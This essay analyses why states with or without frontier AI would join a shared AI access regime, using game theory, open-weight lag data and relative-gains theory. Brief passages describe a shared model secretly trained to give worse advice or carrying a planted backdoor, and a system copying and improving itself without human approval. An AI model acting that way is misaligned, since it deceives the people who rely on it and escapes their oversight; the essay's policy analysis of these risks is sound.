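# Why states with advanced AI would or would not join a shared AI access regime

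## What a shared AI access regime is, and the argument that access would bring states in

A shared AI access regime is an arrangement that gives member states access to advanced AI they hold or build in common, usually in return for accepting rules on how they develop and use the technology. Such regimes exist only as proposals so far. Researchers have published several since 2023, under names such as "an IAEA for AI" and "Chips for Peace". Most of these proposals rely at some point on the argument from access, which is the claim that states want advanced AI enough to join a governance regime and keep its rules in order to get it.

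The argument that access would bring states in is plausible for a country with no AI industry, but harder to accept for countries that can build the leading systems themselves. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the proposals made since 2023 and concluded that an effective treaty would need both the United States and China as parties. But they wrote that sharing AI resources could attract states *not* at the forefront, so the incentive works best on the states whose membership matters least.

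### The Frontier AI Collaborative

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) contains an early version of the idea. It sketches four possible international bodies: a commission of experts, an organisation that sets safety standards and perhaps monitors compliance, a joint project for safety research, and a Frontier AI Collaborative. The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies. Because advanced systems cost so much to develop, it could contract with companies for access to existing systems or pay them to make suitable ones, using money from its members and from development programmes.

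Ho and colleagues give the Collaborative two aims. The first is to spread the benefits of AI. Companies may build systems that work badly in the languages or conditions of poorer countries, price them too high, or withhold the deeper technical access that local developers need. A body that pools money and negotiates in bulk, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does, could fill some of those gaps. The second aim is to give states a legitimate route to powerful AI. Here the precedents are organisations that hold dangerous technology on behalf of many countries, such as the nuclear fuel bank of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Collaborative could offer membership, and its safe technology, to countries that accept a governance regime, such as stricter domestic regulation or limits on military AI.

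The paper presents this membership incentive tentatively, introducing it with the words "more speculatively" both in its overview of why the world may need international governance and in its account of the Collaborative. It also suggests that a technologically strong neutral coalition might calm a race between states, because a state that fell behind would lose less. This benefit would not depend on states accepting rules in exchange for access.

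The paper does not discuss why a state with its own frontier laboratories would want to join the Frontier AI Collaborative. The two challenges it lists for the Collaborative are that poor countries face obstacles deeper than access, such as missing infrastructure and training, and that wide access may spread dangerous technology. It discusses the problem of getting states to participate only for the standards organisation, where one of the remedies it proposes is access to AI technology, "possibly from a Frontier AI Collaborative". A poor state would join the Collaborative to get the technology, but that gives the United States no obvious reason to join.

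This gap is forgivable in a survey of institutional models, but later proposals mostly share it. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a treaty body for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work), together with a moratorium. They call inclusive membership a core incentive for states that a technology race would otherwise sideline, but they expect the consortium to restrict who takes part in its most advanced research. To explain why a state would join without that research, they cite economic benefits and greater global safety, though the appeal to safety is separate from the argument from access.

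*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) is modeled on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" address and gives the leading role to the United States and its democratic allies, so the frontier state is founder and donor. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) combines redistribution and technology transfer with the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities, and is written with the countries in mind that current AI development threatens to leave out. A frontier state has reasons to give, such as allies, markets and wider adoption of its preferred rules. A regime that holds its AI in common would also require it to receive, and whether it has a reason to do that is a separate question.

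### What members could share

"Access" can mean different things. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into resources for building AI, use of finished systems, and money, and adds a share in governance as a further form. A state's decision to join depends a good deal on whether the giver can withdraw what it shares and whether it helps the receiver build its own systems.

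| What the regime shares | Can the giver take it back? | Does it help the receiver build its own systems? |
|---|---|---|
| Use through a controlled interface | Yes, at will | Little, though a user can train an imitation on the outputs |
| Model weights | No, once the receiver has a copy | In part: the receiver can run and adapt the model, but needs much more to train its successor |
| Computing power | Yes for cloud services; hardly for chips already delivered | Yes, given skilled people, data and training methods |
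| Know-how | No | Yes, given computing power |
| Money | Future payments only | Only if someone will sell the chips and the expertise |
| Votes | Depends on the charter, and on who runs the data centres | Not directly |

A controlled interface, or API, lets a user send queries to a model that stays on the provider's machines. The provider can limit what the user does and can end the service. But anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without anyone's permission. Nobody can recall the copies if a safety problem turns up later.

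Dennis and colleagues point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needs change, but has little control over chips in a foreign data centre. Designers might one day build controls into the chips, but Dennis and colleagues say this needs substantial further research. Chips are also of limited use without skilled people, and training recipes are of limited use without chips, so a regime meant to help its members build AI themselves would have to share several of these inputs at once.

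Money is the most flexible item on the list because the recipient can spend it on things other than AI, but a state under export controls can't use it to buy advanced chips. The most unusual item is a vote. A seat in a joint laboratory might give a state a say over which systems the members train, when they deploy them and who may use them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes consensus as a straightforward rule for a joint project. All participating states would have to agree to any decision, so each would have a veto. That veto would be very valuable to a small state, but a state that now decides alone would have to give up some of its authority to grant it.

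The forms of sharing in the table that a provider can withdraw tend to leave the recipient dependent, while those that make the recipient independent can't be taken back. Dennis and colleagues worry about both. A country might come to run its public services on a shared model, and the provider could then threaten to cut it off unless it adopted some policy. Sharing weights and know-how avoids that threat, but it gives more actors the capacity for misuse and strengthens competitors. Roughly the same distinction separates benefit-sharing, which leaves the balance of power about where it was, from power-sharing, which changes it.

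### Three kinds of invited state

A frontier state is one whose companies or laboratories develop the most advanced general-purpose AI. In January 2025 Dennis and colleagues named the United States and China as frontier states, and mentioned France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries whose companies were pursuing frontier capabilities and might eventually join them. In late 2026 the group is still chiefly the United States and China. US export controls restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, and in January 2025 the companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all left China off the list of countries they served. An American offer of access would therefore give China something it cannot simply buy, but it is harder to say what the United States would gain from China's contribution.

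A capable follower has serious AI research, or an essential part of the chip supply chain, but no system at the frontier. France, Canada, the Emirates and the United Kingdom qualify through their research and companies. The Netherlands qualifies through ASML, which dominates the market for machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan, Japan and South Korea hold other parts of the chain. The United States has had to coordinate its chip controls with these last four countries. A regime may need such states more than they need it, which gives them bargaining power. India is a borderline case because it trains many AI researchers, but reportedly only a fifth of them stayed in the country in 2022, and its national programme relies heavily on building applications from open models.

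Most countries are states without capacity, meaning they have neither frontier AI research nor control over any part of the supply chain. They are also largely absent from the negotiations. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) reports that 118 of the 193 members of the United Nations took part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives. Access is the main benefit on offer to these states, but it may be worth less than it appears because about a third of the world's people have no reliable internet connection.

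### Payoffs, outside options and the difference between joining and complying

The argument that access would bring states in relies on only a few ideas from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

A *payoff* is what an outcome is worth to a party, counting everything the party cares about, good and bad. Suppose a state values membership in a regime, including use of the shared systems, at 10, and obeying the rules reduces that value by 4. Its payoff from joining and obeying is 6.

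The *outside option* is the best the state can get by staying out. The state should join if it would stand at 3 on its own, with whatever models it can buy or download, but not if it would stand at 8. The participation condition is the requirement that joining be at least as good as staying out.

An *equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own choice. Two states racing to build stronger AI can be in equilibrium even though each would prefer that both stopped, because a state that stopped alone would fall behind.

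A *side payment* is money or another concession to a party that would otherwise refuse a deal. The state with an outside option of 8 needs a side payment worth at least 2 on top of membership, such as cash or the end of a trade restriction.

Joining and complying are separate decisions. A state can sign a limit on large training runs and then carry one out in secret. In the numbers above it gets 6 if it obeys, and 10 if it cheats and nobody notices. Say that discovery means expulsion, which puts the state back at 3, and call the chance of discovery p. Cheating is then worth, on average,

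(1 − p) × 10 + p × 3 = 10 − 7p.

The expected value of cheating is more than 6, the value of complying, as long as the chance of being caught, p, is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the state's outside option is worth 5.5 instead of 3, it still joins, narrowly, because membership is worth 6. But expulsion is now a mild punishment, and inspectors would have to catch cheating about 89% of the time to deter it. A strong outside option therefore makes a state less likely to join and harder to hold to the rules if it does.

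### The argument in six premises

Put this way, the argument from access has six premises. If any of them is false for a given state, access does not explain why that state would join and comply, though something else might.

1. Access adds to what the state already has or could get without joining. Dennis and colleagues call the opposite case redundancy. By their account users in over 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2 hundreds of millions of times by early 2025, and most of the world could use free models near the frontier. The relevant quantity is the difference that membership makes, which can be small even where the technology is enormously valuable.

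2. Members can keep outsiders from it. Economists call such a benefit excludable. A model that anyone can download is not. Computing power is a better candidate, because it is physical and comes from a concentrated supply chain, and this is a large part of why so many of the treaty proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed are written around it. The United States came close to running a worldwide system of exclusion in 2025. As the Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it, a rule due to take effect that May would have sorted every country into three groups for the purchase of AI chips and the storage of advanced model weights: close allies with almost no restrictions, arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia, and a large middle category. The Trump administration had signalled before the date that it meant to repeal the rule, so exclusion on this scale depends on politics as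 well as on hardware.

3. The value of access exceeds the price of membership. The price includes the cost of following the rules, and possibly inspections, which Ho and colleagues expect some states to resist for fear of exposing secrets to adversaries. It may include a weaker domestic industry, if the rules slow that industry down. Among rivals it also includes whatever the other side gains from the same deal. A state that becomes 5% richer while its main adversary becomes 20% richer may count that as a loss.

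4. The holders are willing to share. One argument in Lawfare is that a frontier model, being software, is non-rivalrous: one country's use leaves just as much for everybody else, so that sharing an American model with China would be "effectively free". That is right about the cost of copying. It leaves out the cost of a lost lead, which is the cost that governments in a race care about, and Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious exactly when AI matters most strategically. Willingness to share with weaker states is easier to find. The United States pledged $100 million for AI capacity and access in developing countries in 2024, and China made "shared benefits" a principle of its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. These are modest programmes, and neither hands over a frontier system.

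5. The invited state believes the promise. Governments have a mixed record on promises of this kind: in 2023 only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. A broken promise of access could also do worse than leave the recipient where it began. A country that had planned around the shared systems, and perhaps gave up building its own, would be more exposed than if it had never joined.

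6. Members keep the rules once they are in. All states may gain if everyone follows a safety standard, while each gains a little more by quietly ignoring it. The worry also works backwards, on the decision to join, because a state that expects others to cheat undetected has less reason to sign. Ho and colleagues note that negotiations over verification are always fraught and often fail, as they did for the Biological Weapons Convention.

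Some of these premises are in tension. A regime that can cut off a member's access can credibly punish cheating, which helps compliance. But this power also makes the original promise of access harder to believe, because a provider can use it to back out or make new demands. Transferring weights and know-how has the opposite effect. The recipient no longer has to fear losing what it was given, but the provider can no longer enforce compliance by threatening to withhold it.

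The argument that access would bring states in may hold for a state without AI capacity. Such a state could gain a good deal even from an interface that somebody else controls, provided that its people are online and the price is low, and a larger partner has little to fear from sharing it. Capable followers vary more, since some of them could hope to become frontier states and would give up that hope if the rules froze the present ranking. For the two frontier states, the argument's premises conflict. A country with several leading laboratories gains little from an interface to a model slightly better or worse than its own. It would gain more from a rival's best weights, its training methods or a veto over its decisions, but the rival has most reason to keep those.

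## What access is worth to a state that already has advanced AI

Evaluators often express the gap between two AI models in months. A model that performs about as well as the best model of a year ago has a lag of 12 months. The same unit can measure how much membership adds to the AI a state could have had without joining.

A state can always use what its own laboratories build. Most states can also use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run, and those have a lag of their own. The outside option is whichever is closer to the frontier, so the marginal value of access is

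max(0, min(own lag, open-weight lag) − lag of the model the regime offers).

The value never falls below zero, because a member can simply ignore a model that is worse than what it has.

Suppose that open-weight models are 4 months behind and that the regime offers the frontier model itself. Suppose also that the cost of joining, in the same unit, is small for a state with no AI industry to regulate and large for a state whose laboratories would have to slow down and admit inspectors. These numbers are invented for illustration:

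| State | Own lag | Value of a frontier model | Cost of joining | Joins? | Value of a model 6 months old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State without capacity | 24 | 4 | 0.5 | Yes | 0 |
| Capable follower | 3 | 3 | 4 | No | 0 |
| Leader | 0 | 0 | 6 | No | 0 |

Only the state without AI capacity joins. Although it is two years behind, access gives it models only 4 months newer than those it could already download. It still joins because it gives up so little in return.

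A cautious provider might prefer to share a model that is six months old, which it has had time to test. The last column shows that no state would then join, not even the one that would give up only half a month by joining, because any state able to run open weights already has a newer model. The exception is a country that can neither run open models nor rent a service that runs them. It would gain 18 months by the formula, but it lacks computers and connections, which it could get from an ordinary aid programme.

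### How far behind the free models are

The four-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. In May 2026 it compared open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, a composite of many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available that day and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, compared with three in its earlier study, which covered 2023 to October 2025.

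"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, because the open model counts as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. When Epoch AI required the open model's estimated score to exceed the closed model's, the lag grew to six months. Epoch adds that the true gap may be larger, since open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers work harder on the public ones, and the leading closed laboratories do not always release their most capable models.

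Other evaluators estimate longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier, using a set of tests that included non-public ones. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the model roughly matched American models only two months older. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, which makes its estimate more credible. But it is an agency of one of the two competing countries, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index by the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady gap between them, while CAISI's results show a widening one.

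The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open models on 70 short cyber tasks and on longer simulated attacks on whole networks. It found a lag of 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026). AISI warns against drawing inferences about other capabilities. The narrowing may not have continued, because by October the lag on Epoch AI's cyber index was 6 to 7 months (*Open-weight models*).

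A range of 4 to 8 months seems fair for the open-weight lag, and the value chosen matters for some states. At 8 months, the state without capacity gains 8 months from a frontier model and 2 months from a model six months old, so it would join in either case. The follower still gains 3 months, because its outside option is what its own laboratories can build. The leader gains nothing at any value of the lag.

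Even a few months of earlier access can be valuable. AISI calls the lag in cyber capability a preparation time, in which defenders who can use the best closed systems can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic's Mythos Preview showed one of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that by September an American developer had found comparable ability to build exploits in a freely downloadable Chinese model. A government with access to Mythos Preview could have spent those five months repairing its own systems. This is probably the strongest argument for access for a state without such a model, and it holds even if the lag is short, but it gives the state whose company built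 the model no reason to join.

Governments can also change the open-weight lag. The strongest open models in all these tests are Chinese, from companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). OpenAI's open-weight model of August 2025 scored 141 on Epoch AI's index, against 152 for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and 158 for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. If Chinese developers stopped publishing and nobody replaced them, the lag of free models would grow by a month every month while the frontier kept moving, and access would become more valuable to everyone who depends on those models. The House Homeland Security Committee says that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Whether outsiders have a good substitute for membership therefore depends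 heavily on China, one of the two states that the regime most needs to attract.

China's lag behind the best American model is nearly the same as the lag of open-weight models. By these measurements, China would gain roughly 4 to 8 months from access to that model. The gain may grow, since *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on copying. Access is therefore worth something to China, but only if it is supplied by the United States, which would have to count China's gain as a loss.

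### Buying, copying and stealing

Besides using open weights, most states can buy access without joining the regime. Dennis and colleagues' redundancy objection therefore applies here too, since market forces alone might spread AI to most places. A state whose ministries and companies can buy the newest released model has a lag close to zero. If the regime offers the same model, it adds at most a lower price or a firmer promise of supply.

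A state cannot buy access to a model if the developer refuses to sell to it, as the leading American companies refuse to sell to China, or if the developer holds the model back. Anthropic, for example, held back Mythos Preview because it judged the model too dangerous for general release. A regime that gave its members held-back models would offer something no customer could buy, but these are also the models their holders are least willing to share.

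A state can also train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. The House Homeland Security Committee claims that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and says that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect outputs. The committee is arguing for countermeasures, so it may overstate the effect, and it is much easier to show that developers collected outputs than to show how much of their progress came from them. If the claim is largely right, China is close behind the frontier partly because of access it already takes without accepting any rules. A successful crackdown would put China further behind and make legitimate access worth more. Until then, joining a regime would mean accepting rules in return for a better version of something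 China already gets through false accounts.

Stealing the weights would close the lag completely until the stolen model became outdated. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, noted in September 2024 that no AI company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Below that level, a company probably can't stop criminal gangs or its own insiders, let alone a state's intelligence service. Companies may have improved since. A government that thinks its spies could get the weights in an emergency will value membership somewhat less, though it can hardly plan its economy around stealing them.

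All of these substitutes help states that are behind. A leading state has nobody to copy, so it needs neither the substitutes nor the regime's model.

### Chips are harder to replace

Good open models weaken an offer of models but strengthen an offer of chips. Running even a free model takes chips, which nobody can copy or download, and a country needs a great many of them to serve its whole population.

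Belfield proposes a full regime that uses access to advanced chips as the incentive to join. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers. An international agency would then check that the national rules met a common standard, and a "Secure Chips Agreement", modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would let only countries with certified rules import the most advanced chips. Companies would have a similar incentive, since a developer that refused oversight could not get enough chips for a large training run.

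The plan can work only if chips are hard to get elsewhere. Belfield argues that they are harder to get than nuclear materials. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The scale of training also makes evasion harder, because the data centres it requires would be difficult to hide or to build from smuggled parts. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train, and a run of 2 × 10^29 may be possible by 2030. The data centre for such a run would hold tens of millions of today's advanced chips, draw as much power as the largest nuclear plants produce, and require cumulative investment of hundreds of billions of dollars.

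The argument depends on Belfield's stated assumption that progress will continue to come largely from more computing power. If better algorithms could substitute for chips, or if developers could spread a training run over many small sites, an offer of chips would be much less attractive.

Epoch AI's data suggest that a state needs far fewer chips to stay some months behind the frontier than to set it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, an open model released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index, close to the 150 of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about a tenth as much computing power to train. The comparison is rough, because Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative and public tests may overstate Kimi K2.5's ability. If it holds, withholding chips would keep a follower from overtaking the leader or serving hundreds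 of millions of users cheaply, but would not set it back very far.

Chips would be a better incentive than models for every state except the United States. China would value an offer of chips because, according to Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, the volume of advanced chips and memory is the binding constraint on its computing power, and cheap electricity cannot make up for it. Many capable followers would also value the offer, since they have the researchers to use the chips. It would give the United States no reason to join, because the United States already has the chips and decides through its export controls who else gets them.

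### The regime can offer only what its members bring

So far the example has assumed that the regime has a frontier model to offer. An international body would have to get that model from a member. This makes the argument from access circular, because access to the model is supposed to persuade states to join, but the regime has a frontier model only if a frontier state has already joined.

Suppose first that neither the United States nor China is a member, and that the best model among the remaining states is 9 months behind the frontier. Open-weight models are 4 to 8 months behind. Access to the pool would then be worth nothing to anyone who can use open-weight models, because members would be accepting rules in return for a worse model than the one they could download.

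If China joins and the United States stays out, the pool contains China's best systems, but Chinese companies already publish much of their best work. In the spring of 2026, Kimi K2.6, an open model, scored 152 on Epoch AI's index, while Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, available only through an interface, scored 149. The difference is within the margin of error, but it gives no sign that Chinese companies were keeping many better models unpublished. China's membership would have given other states little that they did not already have for free, apart from help with running the models.

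If the United States joins, access to the shared pool benefits every other member. China would gain perhaps 4 to 8 months of AI progress. The United States would not gain, because the most advanced systems in the pool would be the ones it supplied.

Whatever the particular numbers, if the pool is only as good as its best member's contribution, that member gains nothing from it. If that member leaves, the next best becomes the leader of a weaker pool and faces the same calculation, so the coalition can break up one member at a time. A leader who expects only access in return is therefore worse off joining if it has to give up anything to do so.

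Belfield's plan and O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* avoid the circularity by making the United States the founder, but both assume it is willing.

### Could the pool be better than its best member?

The circle breaks if members' contributions are complementary, so that together they produce something better than the best member could have alone. If pooling lets the members build a system 7 months ahead of what the leader would otherwise have had, the formula gives the shared model a lag of minus 7. The leader then gains 7 months, more than the 6 it gives up by joining, so it joins. The follower gains 10 and the state without capacity gains 11, so they join as well. This result depends on whether a gain of that size is realistic, which can be partly assessed by looking at each thing members might contribute.

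Finished systems are the easiest contribution to check. In CAISI's evaluation, GPT-5.5 matched or beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on all nine tests. It scored 78% to 44% on a non-public software test, and the two tied at 96% on one mathematics competition. The weaker model might still solve some problems that the stronger one gets wrong, which average scores would not show. Problem-by-problem results would show how often this happens and whether combining the models beats using the stronger one alone at the same cost. But a partner's complementary contribution helps a regime only if it can be withheld from non-members. DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, so even a good result would not give the United States a reason to join.

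A state that leads in AI may gain little from a partner's data, even data it cannot collect itself. Chinese platforms such as WeChat are closed to outside crawlers, so they hold text that American developers cannot collect. Qian doubts that this matters much at the frontier, because developers in both countries begin by training on largely the same internet, of which Chinese makes up only about 1.1%, and because gains increasingly come from post-training, the later stage that uses specialised data and practice environments. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that post-training rose from about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 to a projected 55% in late 2026. China's industry for such data is young, and its laboratories still buy specialised data from others. The House Homeland Security Committee also reports that American firms help supply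 the data for Chinese models. Data therefore seem to flow mostly from the leader to the follower. Training the same model with and without the partner's data, then comparing the two versions on tasks neither had seen, would be a convincing test of the data's value.

The United States already gets many of the AI researchers China could offer. According to Qian, of 100 AI researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still working there in 2025. A regime might bring in more of those who stayed in China, but salaries already attract researchers to the United States without one.

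China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States but is short of advanced chips. Qian argues that the electricity does not give China an advantage, because power cannot replace the missing chips and industry uses almost two-thirds of the supply. That argument is about whether China could catch up alone. In a pool, American chips could run on Chinese power, which might relieve China's shortage of chips and America's shortage of power. Evidence of this potential would be advanced chips sitting idle in the United States, or waiting a long time for a grid connection, while sites in China had spare power. Even then, the United States would have to put its best chips inside its main rival's territory, which its export controls exist to prevent, and it could look for power in friendlier countries first.

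The remaining benefit is computing power, and its value can be roughly calculated. If the largest training runs grow from 2 × 10^25 operations in 2023 to 2 × 10^29 in 2030, as in the projection Belfield uses, they double about every 6.3 months. A partner that let the leader double its largest run would bring the next step forward by about 6 months, and one that added half as much again would bring it forward by about 3.7 months. To make up for the 6 months the leader loses in the example, the other members would have to contribute nearly as much computing power as the leader does. This estimate overstates the benefit of pooling because algorithms improve at the same time, so one doubling of hardware is worth less than 6 months of overall progress. It also assumes chips in distant data centres can work well on a single run.

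American computing power is divided among several competing companies. If a larger training run were worth so much, the United States could get one by combining its own laboratories, without admitting a foreign government. The pool should therefore be compared with what the United States could do through a domestic merger, which leaves less for foreign members to add.

The leader's partners would need to have a great deal of computing power, or some input that the leader lacks and can't buy. Among the capable followers, the more likely candidates are states in the chip supply chain, which would contribute equipment and components more than AI. Belfield's plan for a partnership between the United States and its allies starts with a pilot project before any large investment. Such a pilot could provide some evidence that the leader gains from pooling resources if it trained a system clearly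 ahead of what the strongest member had built on its own by the same date.

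## Sharing technology with a rival

Suppose a pool did give its strongest member something worth having. In a regime that included both the United States and China, each would use systems that its main rival had built. A government has reasons both to want that and to avoid it.

A state might join partly to learn about a rival's technology. A government that can run a rival's best model can measure its abilities and find out where it fails, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The government's engineers may also work out something about how the developer trained it. But few governments would allow this without asking for the same in return, so a state that joins must usually open its own systems too. The further ahead that state is, the more it reveals compared with what it learns.

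Joining may also make a state dependent on the provider. A ministry that reaches a foreign model through an interface sees only the answers, so it can't tell whether the provider has altered the model, records the questions, or has trained it to give slightly worse advice to particular users. Running a copy at home stops the provider from reading the questions, but the copy may still contain hidden behaviour, and no dependable test can rule that out. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn of a similar danger in joint research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*: a partner could plant a backdoor in jointly built infrastructure. Between allies this is mostly a procurement problem, but a state that thinks it may one day fight the provider has to plan for its systems failing or working against it in that conflict.

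### When a partner's gain counts as a loss

Political scientists argued about a more general form of this problem around 1990, with trade and arms in mind. They wanted to know why a state would refuse a deal that made it better off. Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation*, answered that no higher authority protects states from each other, so each must ask who will gain more, as well as whether it will gain at all. A partner that gains more today may use the difference to dominate later. Grieco wrote the value of a deal to a state as

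V − k(W − V),

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds the gap between them. He expected k to be higher towards an old adversary than towards an ally, higher in security than in economic matters, and higher where a state can easily turn its gains into power. By all three tests, k would be high for advanced AI shared between the United States and China.

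In a simpler and harsher version, each state subtracts k times the other's entire gain from its own. Suppose pooling gives the leader 2 and the follower 10. The leader then values the deal at 2 − 10k and the follower at 10 − 2k. The last two columns of the table show the smallest side payment from the follower that would persuade the leader to join, and what the deal is worth to the follower after that payment.

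| k | Value to the leader | Value to the follower | Side payment needed | Value to the follower after paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 9.6 |
| 0.5 | −3 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.8 | −6 | 8.4 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 1 | −8 | 8 | 4 | 0 |

The leader refuses if k exceeds 0.2, meaning that it minds a unit of the rival's gain more than a fifth as much as it values a unit of its own. The follower accepts at every k up to 1. If both sides have the same k between 0.2 and 1, only the leader refuses, because it has less to gain.

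A side payment can fix this for moderate values of k. At k = 0.5, a payment of 2 raises the leader's gain to 4 and lowers the follower's to 8. The leader then values the deal at 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0, which is just enough to accept, and the follower values it at 8 − 0.5 × 4 = 6. But the deal's total value to the two sides is 12 × (1 − k) whatever the payment, so it shrinks as suspicion grows. At k = 1 the total is zero, and neither side can benefit unless the other is worse off. A payment of 4 leaves both where they would be without a deal, and any other payment leaves one of them worse off.

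Grieco's own formula is less harsh because it penalises only the gap. The two values therefore always add up to 12, and a payment of 4, which leaves each side with 6, satisfies both however high k is. Which version fits better depends on what the AI does. An even split should reassure two governments that fear falling behind in wealth or influence. But if both gain better tools for attacking the other's power grid, an even split leaves both less safe, and the harsher version fits better.

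Duncan Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states may care about relative gains but argued that this concern weakens quickly as the number of states grows. Two states that cooperate may gain unequally, but both gain relative to the states that stayed out. To include this effect in the example, suppose the leader subtracts k times the *average* gain of all other states. If the follower is the only other state, the leader's valuation is the same as before. If there are five other states and only the follower gains, the average gain is 2, so the leader values the deal at 2 − 2k and accepts it at every k below 1.

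This is encouraging for a regime among many middle-sized powers, but much less so for one that includes the two frontier states, because the calculation gives every other state the same weight. If Washington worries a great deal about China and hardly at all about the other four, the average matters little and the result for the leader is again 2 − 10k. Snidal thought that relative gains did the most damage to cooperation in a contest between two powers.

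Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) examines why states worry about a rival gaining more from cooperation than they do. The states in his model care only about their own welfare, but either can attack the other later, and whichever gained more is better placed to win. Cooperation breaks down when war is worth fighting despite the losses, but the same states can cooperate when the losses would be too great, because the gap in gains then no longer matters.

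Suppose each point of the gap adds half a percentage point to the chance that the follower later attacks and takes something worth 100 to the leader. With a gap of 8, the leader loses 4 on average, so it refuses a deal that seemed to give it 2. If war is so destructive that the follower would never attack, the gap does the leader no harm and the leader accepts, even though its goals are the same in both cases.

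Powell's argument seems to me the most useful of the three for AI, because it ties k to something that can change.

Nuclear weapons make war between the United States and China ruinous, which is one reason the two can trade heavily while preparing to fight each other. Advanced AI could weaken that restraint. Cyberattacks cost little, and states already carry them out without starting a war. A state with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could break agreements without consequences, might again see force as a usable option. Two governments could therefore share a weather model but refuse to share a model that finds security flaws in each other's networks.

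### What is safe to give may be too little

Selling China cheap medicines that an American model had helped to discover would be benefit-sharing, because the balance of power between the United States and China would stay about the same. Giving China the model's weights, or a vote on what to train next, would be power-sharing. The terms of a transfer also matter, since a yearly grant is a benefit but a huge transfer that the giver cannot take back could pay for a rival programme.

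A cautious state can keep its offer to a rival harmless by supplying an older model or one limited to a narrow use such as medicine or logistics, filtering the model's answers, and monitoring its users. Each precaution also makes the offer less attractive to the rival.

China may gain very little from shared access. At its present lag, an American model that was six months old would gain it two months at most. In return, an ambitious regime might require China to stop developing frontier models altogether. China would then lose its independence, its chance of taking the lead, and its protection against a broken promise. It is unlikely to accept that for two months of progress. To make a serious offer, the United States would have to share power with China, the state it least wants to strengthen.

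The gap narrows if the regime requires less. Help with cyber defence might be enough to persuade a rival to report accidents or accept a common safety test, though not to close its laboratories. The leader might also accept a real loss of power if it feared the alternative enough, for instance if it thought a desperate rival would bomb its data centres before they could produce a decisive advantage.

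Some technology is safe to share with a rival because the giver benefits when the rival has it. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States shared the basic designs of Permissive Action Links with the Soviet Union. These devices prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapon secrets. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that, for similar reasons, a state might share some AI safety techniques, such as a reliable way to stop a system from copying and improving itself without human approval.

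Technology that a state wants its rival to have makes a poor incentive for joining a regime. If the United States wants China to have a safety technique whatever China does, it can't credibly threaten to withhold it. Access works as an incentive only when the giver would be willing to withhold the technology, and states usually prefer not to give rivals that kind of technology at all.

### What joint work reveals

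A contributor can lose secrets even if the regime never transfers a frontier model. Much of a laboratory's advantage comes from details outsiders don't see, such as how it selects its data, which experiments failed, and how it keeps a very large training run from going wrong. If engineers from both countries trained a model together, they would learn these things from each other and remember them after the project ended. The leader's engineers would probably have more to teach. A follower could lose secrets too, because an inventory of its chips might reveal how it obtained them.

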